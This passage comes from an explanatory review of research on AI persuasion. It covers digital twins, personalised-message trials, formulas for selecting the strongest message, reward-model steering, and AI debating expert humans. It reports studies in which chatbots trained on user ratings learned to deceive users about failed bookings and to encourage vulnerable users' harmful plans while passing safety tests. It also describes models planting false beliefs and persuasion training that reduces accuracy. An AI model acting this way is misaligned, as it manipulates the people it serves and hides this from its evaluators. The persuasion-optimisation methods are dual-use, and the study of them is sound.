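Peng and colleagues gave digital twins a harder test. They used a public dataset in which a representative sample of Americans had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They created a twin of each person by putting that person's answers into GPT-4.1's prompt. Then 1,784 of the same people took part in 19 new preregistered studies, and their twins answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness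 to share an article.

Accuracy here means 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation measures whether people with higher answers also had twins with higher answers. The last column converts the correlation into the chance that the twins' answers put two random people in the right order, assuming answers follow bell curves.

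| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation | Pairs of people in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 | 53% |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 | 55% |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 | 56% |

Hundreds of answers therefore produced no significant gain in accuracy over 14 demographic facts, and only a small gain in ranking people. (The model with no personal information beat a coin toss at ranking because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

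The two measures can diverge because twins may rank people correctly even when their answers are too high or too low. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A demographic simulation might answer 3 for both, while their twins answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the twins' answers show which person feels less in control. A campaign looking for the most receptive people needs the right order more than the right level, so the correlation of 0.20 is the more relevant result.

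The original study of interview-based agents reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them for each person across all the questions. Such correlations can be high just because people share many views. For example, nearly everyone agrees more strongly that honesty matters than that taxes should double. A simulation that gave these typical answers for everyone would correlate well with each person's answers, but it would be useless for telling people apart.

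Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distorted people's answers:

- They were not individual enough. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer on average to those of the model with no personal information than to those of their human counterparts.
- They relied on stereotypes. Their answers were closest of all to those of simulations that had only demographic facts.
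- They represented some people better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- They leaned towards certain opinions. They trusted other people more than their counterparts did and were more accepting of algorithmic hiring.
- They were too rational and too well informed. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to know it.

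Although the twins were generally too rational, they did show the default effect, which is people's tendency to stick with whatever option is preselected. They showed it strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment. A campaign that checked its twins only against famous findings would therefore be overconfident in them.

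Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Centaur, the model trained on psychological experiments, but none improved the results much. The highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with less randomness in its answers. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer looks more respectable than the others. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* also reports modest success in forecasting people's reactions on social media.

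Park and colleagues repeated some of these tests and got better results. Their simulations built from interviews and surveys matched the person's own answers 73% of the time and the answers of a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time. Simulations built from demographics matched the person 61% of the time and the simulation with no personal information 75% of the time. Rich personal information can therefore produce a simulation that resembles the individual more than it resembles a generic respondent.

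The difference probably comes mostly from the questions, though the model could also explain it, since Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any model Peng and colleagues tried. The General Social Survey asks about religion, family and trust in institutions, which people also discuss when they tell their life story. Peng and colleagues asked about situations that the earlier questionnaire hadn't covered. Settling this would require running both tests with the same model. If the questions are the main reason, the lower result is the better guide to persuasion, because a new message also puts a person in a situation that their file doesn't cover.

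Neither study measured whether a twin can predict how a message changes the person it represents, because the researchers could compare only average effects. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, richer information reduced the median overestimate of those effects from 8.2 times with demographics to 4.9 times with interviews and surveys, which is still far too large to use without correction.

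*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could imitate how a particular person talks. Friends and colleagues of one of the researchers chatted with two anonymous participants and guessed which was the researcher. They found a model given ten years of the researcher's messages more convincing than friends posing as the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, but chose the real researcher over the model in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, chance could explain both results. Convincing imitation would raise concerns about fraud, but it wouldn't show that the model could predict which argument would change the researcher's mind.

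### Learning what people don't volunteer

A persuader rarely has a two-hour interview to work from, but a chatbot can collect information during a conversation. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, brings together two years of the institute's experiments, with more than 80,000 participants. In one game, a model talks with a person and tries to guess a personal fact that the person is concealing. The institute reports that models can infer hidden information this way.

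How worrying this ability is depends on how it compares with guessing. If the hidden fact is whether someone has children and 60% of players do, a model that always predicts yes is right 60% of the time without using the conversation. A model that is right 75% of the time has picked up something from the conversation, though it might be no more than a perceptive stranger would. The game could also understate the risk, because players know they have something to hide, while people who ask a chatbot for advice usually have no reason to be on their guard.

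A chatbot may not have to infer much. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) describes an experiment in which chatbots designed to draw out personal data got people to reveal up to 12.5 times more of it. Ordinary conversation also reveals personality. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Peters and colleagues in which language models inferred users' main personality traits from free-form chats more accurately than earlier methods trained for the purpose.

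A persuader can know such facts without knowing how to use them. A model might correctly infer that someone is anxious but fail to predict whether a frightening leaflet would make them go to a clinic or throw the leaflet away. But a fraudster can do harm without such a prediction, by using the facts to pose as someone's bank or relative.

### Trials of personalised messages

Researchers can avoid the problem of measuring individual reactions by testing personalisation directly. They randomly assign some people to a message written using their personal details and others to a message written without them, then compare the average effects. If the model correctly predicts what persuades each person, the personalised messages should be more persuasive on average. Four prominent studies reached different conclusions.

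Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT had matched to a person's personality, politics or moral values were more influential than messages without that match. This result comes from seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. The messages covered consumer products and political appeals such as climate action. The researchers needed only a short prompt naming the trait to get ChatGPT to write a matched message.

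In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a topic online with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The odds are therefore 0.644 ÷ 0.356 ≈ 1.81, so the widely reported 81% is an increase in the odds of greater agreement, not in the number of people who changed their minds.

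In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people in real time, using their personal details. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the generic ones.

The largest test of personalisation is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). The AI Security Institute, which helped run the research, describes three experiments on 19 models and more than 700 political issues. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* reports a sample of nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 91,000 conversations. Personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average.

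These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues' headline result compares a personalised GPT-4 with a human opponent who had no personal details. The advantage therefore combines the effect of the details with any advantage GPT-4 already had. GPT-4 without the details was not significantly better than people, but this doesn't show that the details made the difference, because the gap between a significant result and a non-significant one could easily be due to chance. The 81% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%.

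Matz and colleagues often compared a matched message with one written for a different kind of person. A shy reader may dislike an advertisement full of parties, so this comparison can show a difference even if the matched message is no better than a good generic one. Their participants also mostly judged how persuasive the messages were, and those judgments are easier to influence than opinions on political issues. People may like a message that suits their personality without changing their minds.

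The results of the two studies of political attitudes are consistent with each other. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points and each version of a message goes to 2,000 people, chance typically shifts the difference between two versions by about 0.8 points. A trial of that size would usually miss a gain of half a point, while one with tens of thousands of people could detect it. Personal details of the kind these studies used most likely make political messages slightly more persuasive.

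### How much targeting could gain

A simple calculation shows why even a model that knows something about each person may gain little. Suppose a campaign has two messages that are equally effective on average. For each person, take the effect of message A minus the effect of message B. If these differences follow a bell curve, sending each person the message that a model expects to work better for them gains, compared with sending everyone the same message:

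gain ≈ 0.4 × ρ × σ

where σ is the spread of the true differences between people and ρ is the correlation of the predicted differences with the true ones. If everyone reacts alike, σ is zero and there is nothing to gain. If the model can't tell people apart, ρ is zero and the result is the same. When one message is better on average, the gain is smaller still, because the campaign would have sent most people the right message anyway.

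| Spread of differences (σ) | Accuracy of prediction (ρ) | Gain if messages are equally good | Gain if one is 1 point better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.2 | 0.16 points | less than 0.01 |
| 2 points | 1 | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 points | 0.2 | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 points | 1 | 4.0 points | 3.5 points |

The value of 0.2 is based on how well the twins rank people by their answers. It is probably too high for reactions, which are harder to predict. The spread is harder to estimate. Demographic groups differ only slightly, which suggests that it isn't huge, but people within a group may still differ a lot.

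A model that can write many messages has more to choose from, but this makes up for only some of the poor prediction. With ten equally good messages whose effects vary independently, the gain in the first row rises from 0.16 to about 0.43 points. By comparison, a campaign in the earlier invented example could gain 1.5 points by sending everyone the strongest of four messages. Finding a stronger message requires only forecasts of average effects, which language models predict much better than individual effects.

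A small average gain could hide a large effect on a few people. If personal information made a message 30 points more effective for 1% of recipients and no more effective for anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.3 points. Researchers running a trial would record this as a minor benefit of personalisation, even if the 1% were people in a crisis whom the message had exploited. To detect the large effect, they would have to identify the vulnerable group in advance and recruit enough of its members to measure them separately.

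The trials are also weak evidence about chatbots that have talked with someone for months, because most of them gave the model only a short list of traits or answers. A longer history might improve the model's predictions, although the experience with digital twins suggests that more information helps less than one would expect. A chatbot with no prior information about a person can still respond to the objections that the person raises. Both the personalised and the generic chatbots in the *Science* study could do this, so the difference between them measures the effect of the extra personal information and excludes any gain from responding to what the person says.

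## How a predictor can be turned into a persuader

A forecast can change people's minds only if someone uses it to decide what they will read or hear. A campaign can forecast the effects of messages it already has and send the one predicted to persuade best. A developer can build forecasts into a chatbot so that it favours replies predicted to persuade. A chatbot can also track what one person believes and adapt during the conversation, but there is much less evidence that this persuades real people.

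### Choosing the strongest message

Message selection means using predicted effects to pick one of several existing messages. Suppose a campaign has N messages, and their true effects have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ. Put the predictions on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call a message's prediction z. If the predictions correlate with the true effects at r, and both follow bell curves, then

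expected true effect = μ + r × σ × z

A message with a prediction one standard deviation above average is therefore better than average by only r × σ, because part of its high score is error. The campaign sends the message with the highest z. The highest of N random draws from a standard bell curve is m(N) on average, which is 1.03 for four draws and 1.87 for 20. A randomly chosen message has an expected effect of μ, so the gain from using the predictions is

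expected gain = r × σ × m(N)

Suppose a persuader uses a model to pick the message with the highest predicted effect from 20 candidates, whose true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the predicted and true effects have a correlation of 0.4, the chosen message will beat the average candidate by about 0.4 × 2 × 1.87 ≈ 1.5 points on average, where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.85, the gain is about 3.2 points.

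| Messages to choose from | m(N) | Gain if r = 0.4 | Gain if r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.6 points | 5.5 points |

The benefit of adding messages shrinks quickly. At a correlation of 0.4, going from 20 messages to 1,000 gains the campaign another 1.1 points. It would gain the same amount by keeping its 20 messages and raising the correlation to about 0.7.

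The column for 0.4 is more realistic because the messages in one campaign are all meant to move people in the same direction, as they were in the survey megastudies, where GPT-4's correlation was 0.47. The formula also treats the messages as independent draws. Twenty rewordings of one argument would all have nearly the same effect, so σ would be much smaller than 2 and there would be little to gain from choosing among them.

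A real campaign wouldn't choose at random either. If its staff could predict effects with a correlation of 0.3, switching to a model with a correlation of 0.4 would gain only (0.4 − 0.3) × 2 × 1.87 ≈ 0.4 points. GPT-4 did about as well as pooled experts in the megastudies, so it would most help small groups that can't consult a panel of experts, and would add almost no accuracy for campaigns that can.

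GPT-4 overestimates effects, but this doesn't change how it ranks messages if it inflates every effect by the same factor. Doubling every prediction also doubles the spread of the predictions, so z and r stay the same too. An even overestimate therefore offers little protection against someone who only wants to know which message is worst for the public. Uneven overestimates can change the ranking. If a model exaggerates vivid stories fivefold and statistics only twofold, it will predict 10 points for a story worth 2 and 8 points for a statistic worth 4, and the campaign will send the weaker message.

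### The test on anti-vaccination posts

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested this kind of misuse on social media posts that might discourage people from getting vaccinated against COVID-19. Researchers had already measured the posts' effects on real people, so the test didn't require exposing anyone to them again. GPT-4 predicted how much each post would lower people's intention to get vaccinated. In the 2024 preprint, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.49, and the five posts that GPT-4 ranked as most harmful had lowered intentions by 2.77 points.

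A correlation of 0.49 puts about 66% of pairs in the right order, much as in the survey megastudies. There is no sign that GPT-4 forecasts the effects of harmful messages less accurately than those of helpful ones, and no obvious reason why it would. Selection accounts for only part of the 2.77 points. If an average post from the collection lowered intentions by 2 points, choosing with GPT-4 added only 0.77. The figure also measures the intentions people reported right after reading a post that researchers showed them.

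Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but still help someone find the most harmful ones in an existing set. A request to rank posts by their effect on vaccination could also come from a content moderator who wants to deal with the worst posts first, so safeguards against harmful selection are harder to design than safeguards against harmful writing.

### Steering a chatbot with predicted reactions

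A campaign that selects messages is limited to what people have already written. A language model can write new ones, and a reward model, which is trained to score another model's outputs, can rate how persuasive each one is likely to be. Developers can use these scores to choose among drafts or to train the writing model to produce higher-scoring text.

The best evidence that this works on people comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), the *Science* study of nearly 77,000 people in which personalisation increased persuasion by less than a point. Participants reported their opinions on a political issue before and after a conversation with a language model. To build the reward model, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on more than 56,000 conversations with known opinion changes, training it to predict the change from the conversation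 so far. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

Choosing among drafts of a reply is message selection repeated at every turn. The best of 12 random draws averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, but 12 drafts of the same reply are much more alike than 12 separate campaign messages, so each choice can gain only a little. These small gains can add up over a conversation.

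The reward model added about 2.3 points to the average change in opinion for Meta's open-weight Llama models, but only about 0.6 points for leading proprietary models, which their developers had already trained extensively. Across the study, training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most successful prompt was an instruction to focus on facts and evidence. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o released a few months apart differed by about 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

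Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot doesn't need the largest model. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that even very small, easily obtained models can be fine-tuned to persuade as well as the largest commercial ones. The expensive part was collecting tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured. Anyone who obtained the finished reward model could use it without repeating that work.

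Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 factual claims that the models made, and found that methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With the prompt that concentrated on facts, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. A model that has to produce many facts in a few minutes may run out of true ones, so this needn't mean that falsehoods persuade better than truths. But a reward model that scores only the change in opinion doesn't measure accuracy, so it does nothing to stop a chatbot from drifting from persuasion into deception, even if its developer never wanted that.

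Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested how further training changes a model's effect on real readers and found a different pattern. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. The texts came from three versions of a small Llama model: one trained on conspiracy websites, one trained further on persuasive arguments, and one trained further still on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 in Cohen's d. Adding the pairs increased it by only another 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

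Hackenburg and colleagues found the opposite. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made no significant difference, but learning from measured reactions did. Data quality probably explains part of this. Dalmiere and colleagues labelled one argument stronger than another if its readers' ratings had risen more, but different people may have read the two arguments. If one of them was easier to persuade, the model learned from a wrong label. Tens of thousands of measured conversations average out much more of this noise than a small set of pairs.

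The gain of 0.30 also needs some caution, because Dalmiere and colleagues measured it against the model trained on conspiracy websites. That training may have made the model's texts less convincing, in which case the next stage partly reversed that effect. In the same study, GPT-4's texts moved readers no more than a neutral text did, although GPT-4's messages have moved people in other experiments. The texts or the measure may have made it hard for any model to show an effect.

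### Training on users' approval

A developer can end up with a manipulative model without predicting attitudes. Many chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which gives developers free training data. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what a model learns when it is trained to earn such ratings. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model that almost always behaved well. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, other language models rated its replies as those users would, and training made highly rated behaviour more likely.

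The simulated users brought four kinds of problem to the chatbot, and each taught it something different:

- Some wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and liked replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Some asked it to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that they couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
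- Some were undecided about a harmful action and gave better ratings later if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it. It learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Some asked political questions that revealed their own opinion. It learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, every simulated user rewarded them. This was unrealistic, because many people who ask a chatbot about an addiction would rather hear an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first set of conversations with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

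Such a model is hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an evaluator who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no vulnerable users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the trained models often scored no worse than the original, and sometimes better. Williams and colleagues also mixed safety examples into the training, but this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes taught the chatbot subtler forms of manipulation.

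The chatbot could target users this way even though language models are poor at predicting how individuals will react. A rough prediction was enough, because the descriptions implied that vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Real people are rarely so easy to sort, although telling a chatbot that it's the only one who understands them is a fairly strong sign that someone is vulnerable.

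This study shows that a chatbot can learn manipulation from ordinary-looking feedback without anyone asking for it. No real person was manipulated, so we can't use the study to estimate how often real users would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that the cause is the imperfect feedback rather than their training method, and they saw similar results in preliminary tests with another method. A company that trains on its users' ratings would run the same risk if even a small minority of them gave high ratings to responses that misled them.

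### Modelling a listener during a conversation

A good human persuader notices which arguments are working and adjusts their approach. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) recorded the information a chatbot would need to do the same. GPT-5 argued with participants about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", always taking the side each participant leaned against. After each of GPT-5's messages, participants rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100.

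The study's main comparison involved 171 real people: 32 discussed standard debate topics by text, 24 spoke aloud, and 106 discussed a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. All three groups changed their minds significantly more than a control group that discussed something unrelated. If the total of 171 includes the control group, that group had only nine members, so the study is weak evidence of how large the effects were.

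Moore and colleagues sorted 84 people into two groups by how their belief ratings changed during the conversation. In one group, people ended up about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. In the other, they moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. Messages that relied more on authority were associated with less persuasion, both in these conversations and in the 750 debates from Salvi and colleagues' study that Moore and colleagues reanalysed. This is only a correlation, and GPT-5 may have cited authorities more often to people who were already resisting.

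A chatbot with access to these ratings might stop arguing once someone's belief had shifted, before it shifted back, or drop an argument that wasn't working. Moore and colleagues didn't compare a persuader that tracks beliefs with one that doesn't, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* trains persuaders against listeners who follow different rules for changing their minds. In it, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game between a prosecutor and a court. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the court wants to reach the right verdict. An ideally rational court would update its belief by Bayes' rule. If it starts at 50% and hears evidence that is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty,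 it should move to 75%. Real people often move less, and a simple rule for this is

new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × belief by Bayes' rule

where χ (chi) is between 0 and 1 and measures how stubborn the listener is. With χ = 0.4, the court moves only to 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 75 = 65%. Other rules describe listeners who ignore how likely guilt was at the start, or who hold on to a conclusion they prefer.

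Small models that trained against a variety of such listeners changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models that trained only against rational ones. These are relative gains, so if a model trained only against rational listeners moved a listener by 20 points, one with the varied training would move it by 20.5 to 22.4. The advantage also held against GPT-5-mini, a newer model that hadn't served as a listener in training. However, every listener was a language model, and the only people in the study were crowdworkers who checked the labels on the evidence. The study supports the idea that varied practice makes a persuader more adaptable, but it doesn't show that such a persuader would do better with people.

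An AI agent can also change people's beliefs without arguing, by controlling what they see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making one character believe that another is in the break room. The models could only move objects and direct characters between rooms. To create a false belief, a model might let a character see a clock in the cupboard, send the character out, and then move the clock. Harder goals involved beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

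GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 people who did the same tasks for comparison. Both the models and the people were trying to influence simulated characters, who believed whatever they had last seen or heard. A real colleague might notice being sent out of the room, or come back to check the clock. All the models, like the people, succeeded more often at creating true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider encouraging. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of those with a true one. This gap may shrink as models get better at planning, because creating a false belief mainly requires the extra step of hiding something.

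An assistant that chooses which emails, search results or documents to show its user has this kind of control in real life. A test that examines only what the assistant writes could miss a false impression it created by leaving documents out.

### Optimising against a flawed simulator

Simulated listeners let a developer test millions of replies without recruiting anyone. But a persuader trained against a simulator learns which replies change the simulator's output, and those replies may not persuade real people.

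Moore and colleagues compared five leading models with a trivial persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". The trivial persuader ranked second of the six when an ordinary language model played the listener, and first when the listener's prompt also described how its beliefs were connected. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition raised the simulated listener's belief from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3%. A developer who trained a chatbot to persuade this listener would reward it for repeating a claim.

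The researchers then built a more structured listener, which stores a handful of related beliefs as linked probabilities. A language model breaks each message into separate claims, each claim slightly raises or lowers the probabilities of the relevant beliefs, and the model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. With this listener, the trivial persuader ranked last, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much less persuasive than it had with the other two listeners. Changing the simulated listener could therefore change an evaluator's conclusion about which model is most dangerous.

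The structured listener's accuracy about people is less certain. A language model rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for how humanlike they were, against 80 for real ones. But when Moore and colleagues compared its final beliefs with those of real people who had started with similar beliefs, its average error was 0.143, hardly better than the ordinary listener's 0.145. They also didn't test the trivial persuader on people. Repetition can make a claim seem somewhat more believable, though it is very unlikely to move anyone from 3% to 92%.

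The selection formula helps to explain why more optimisation makes such errors worse. A simulator's score for a message is the true effect plus an error:

score = true effect + error

If true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and the scores correlate with them at 0.4, the scores must have a standard deviation of 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 points. The top-scoring message of 20 then scores on average 1.87 standard deviations, or about 9.3 points, above the mean, but its true effect is only 1.5 points above the mean. The top-scoring message of 1,000 scores 16.2 points above the mean, and its true effect is 2.6 points above. Searching fifty times as many messages therefore raises the predicted gain by about 7 points but the true gain by only about 1.

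The true effect keeps rising in this example because the errors follow a bell curve, but simulators can also make rare, enormous errors, as with the slogan. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a phrase that the simulator scores at 50 points but that has no effect on people. A chatbot that picks the highest-scoring of 12 drafts will have such a draft among its options only 11% of the time. If it picks from 1,000, it will almost always have one, and will then do no better with people than if it had chosen at random. Training that adjusts a model's parameters involves a much longer search, so it is even more likely to find the phrase.

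This may be one reason Hackenburg and colleagues' method worked. Their reward model was trained on real changes of opinion, the chatbot chose from only a dozen or so drafts at a time, and the researchers measured the result on new people. It also means that success against simulated listeners, as in Cheng and colleagues' study, isn't evidence of power to persuade real people. The same doubt partly applies to Williams and colleagues' results, since their chatbot may have learned responses that please a language model playing a gullible user but wouldn't please a real one.

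Varying the simulated listeners makes it harder for a persuader to rely on one simulator's mistakes, but it doesn't help with mistakes that all the simulators share. The only dependable check is to test the persuader on people and correct the simulator where it was wrong. Moore and colleagues note that more faithful simulators would help both people who audit persuasive systems and people who want to manipulate others. A company whose chatbot has millions of users needs a simulator less, because it can directly observe which replies keep people talking, get a thumbs up or lead to a purchase.

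## How much AI moves people, in trials and outside them

In text conversations lasting about 15 minutes, leading AI models change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. Nobody has shown an effect that large outside a trial. Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is, and the answer depends partly on why AI does so well in trials.

### AI against expert persuaders

The most demanding comparison comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or an AI model, chosen at random, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with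 an AI about a non-political topic.

The AI models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, moved participants about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table gives the results for their human competitors, in points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
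| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 43 who came back had eight hours of coaching, in which they could argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their conversations. Coaching raised their persuasive effect by only about 1 point, which could be chance.

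The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, it replied with 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. A real campaign would have no reason to limit its chatbot this way. But the experiment also held people back, because they couldn't paste in text or start typing before their partner had replied. A campaigner with a file of prepared paragraphs might narrow the gap.

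In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) doubts that we can learn much about ordinary donations from gifts of less than a pound. The conversations were also in text, so the canvassers couldn't use their voice or presence.

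*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI increased the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. As in the climate megastudy, effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. Giving people more information changed their attitudes, but there was no evidence that it changed what they did.

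### Voters and conspiracy theories

People usually hold firmer views about election candidates than about single policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change these views too in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk for three to five rounds with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations moved voters towards the candidate they had liked less, and by more than video advertisements typically do. This comparison somewhat favours the AI, because a conversation takes more of a voter's time and attention than an advertisement.

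Although the models in these experiments had instructions to stay truthful, they produced more inaccurate claims for some candidates than for others. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit such gaps in models' information. A campaign could therefore benefit from false claims without requesting them.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI has to argue for the truth to persuade people. In their experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. The first three experiments used GPT-4o. In two of them the model was allowed to lie, and in the other it had to use only accurate arguments. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from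 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

GPT-4o with permission to lie was, on average, about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at refuting one, with or without its safeguards. In the first experiment, however, 16% of the people it argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those it argued into one. Participants also rated the AI's arguments more highly when it was promoting a theory. Participants in the expert trials didn't seem to notice falsehoods either. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

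The accuracy rule reduced the spread of false beliefs by more than 60% and left the refutations almost as effective as before. Some of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. True facts can mislead when a persuader leaves out their context, and a fact-checker who looked at each claim separately would find nothing wrong. For example, governments have run secret experiments on their own citizens, but that is no evidence that they are spraying chemicals from airliners.

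In the fourth experiment, newer models were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14 points, because it usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. Models of similar ability can therefore differ greatly in how much harm they do when told to mislead.

Costello and colleagues also found limits to the damage. In the first experiment, participants whom the AI had misled then had a second conversation that corrected its false claims, and their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, from a chatbot, after the researchers had told participants that they had been misled. Outside a trial, a correction might come much later or not at all. The fourth experiment asked people to write a social media post about the theory.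 The share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against the theory, and rose by at most 9 points with any model that argued for it.

### How long the effects last

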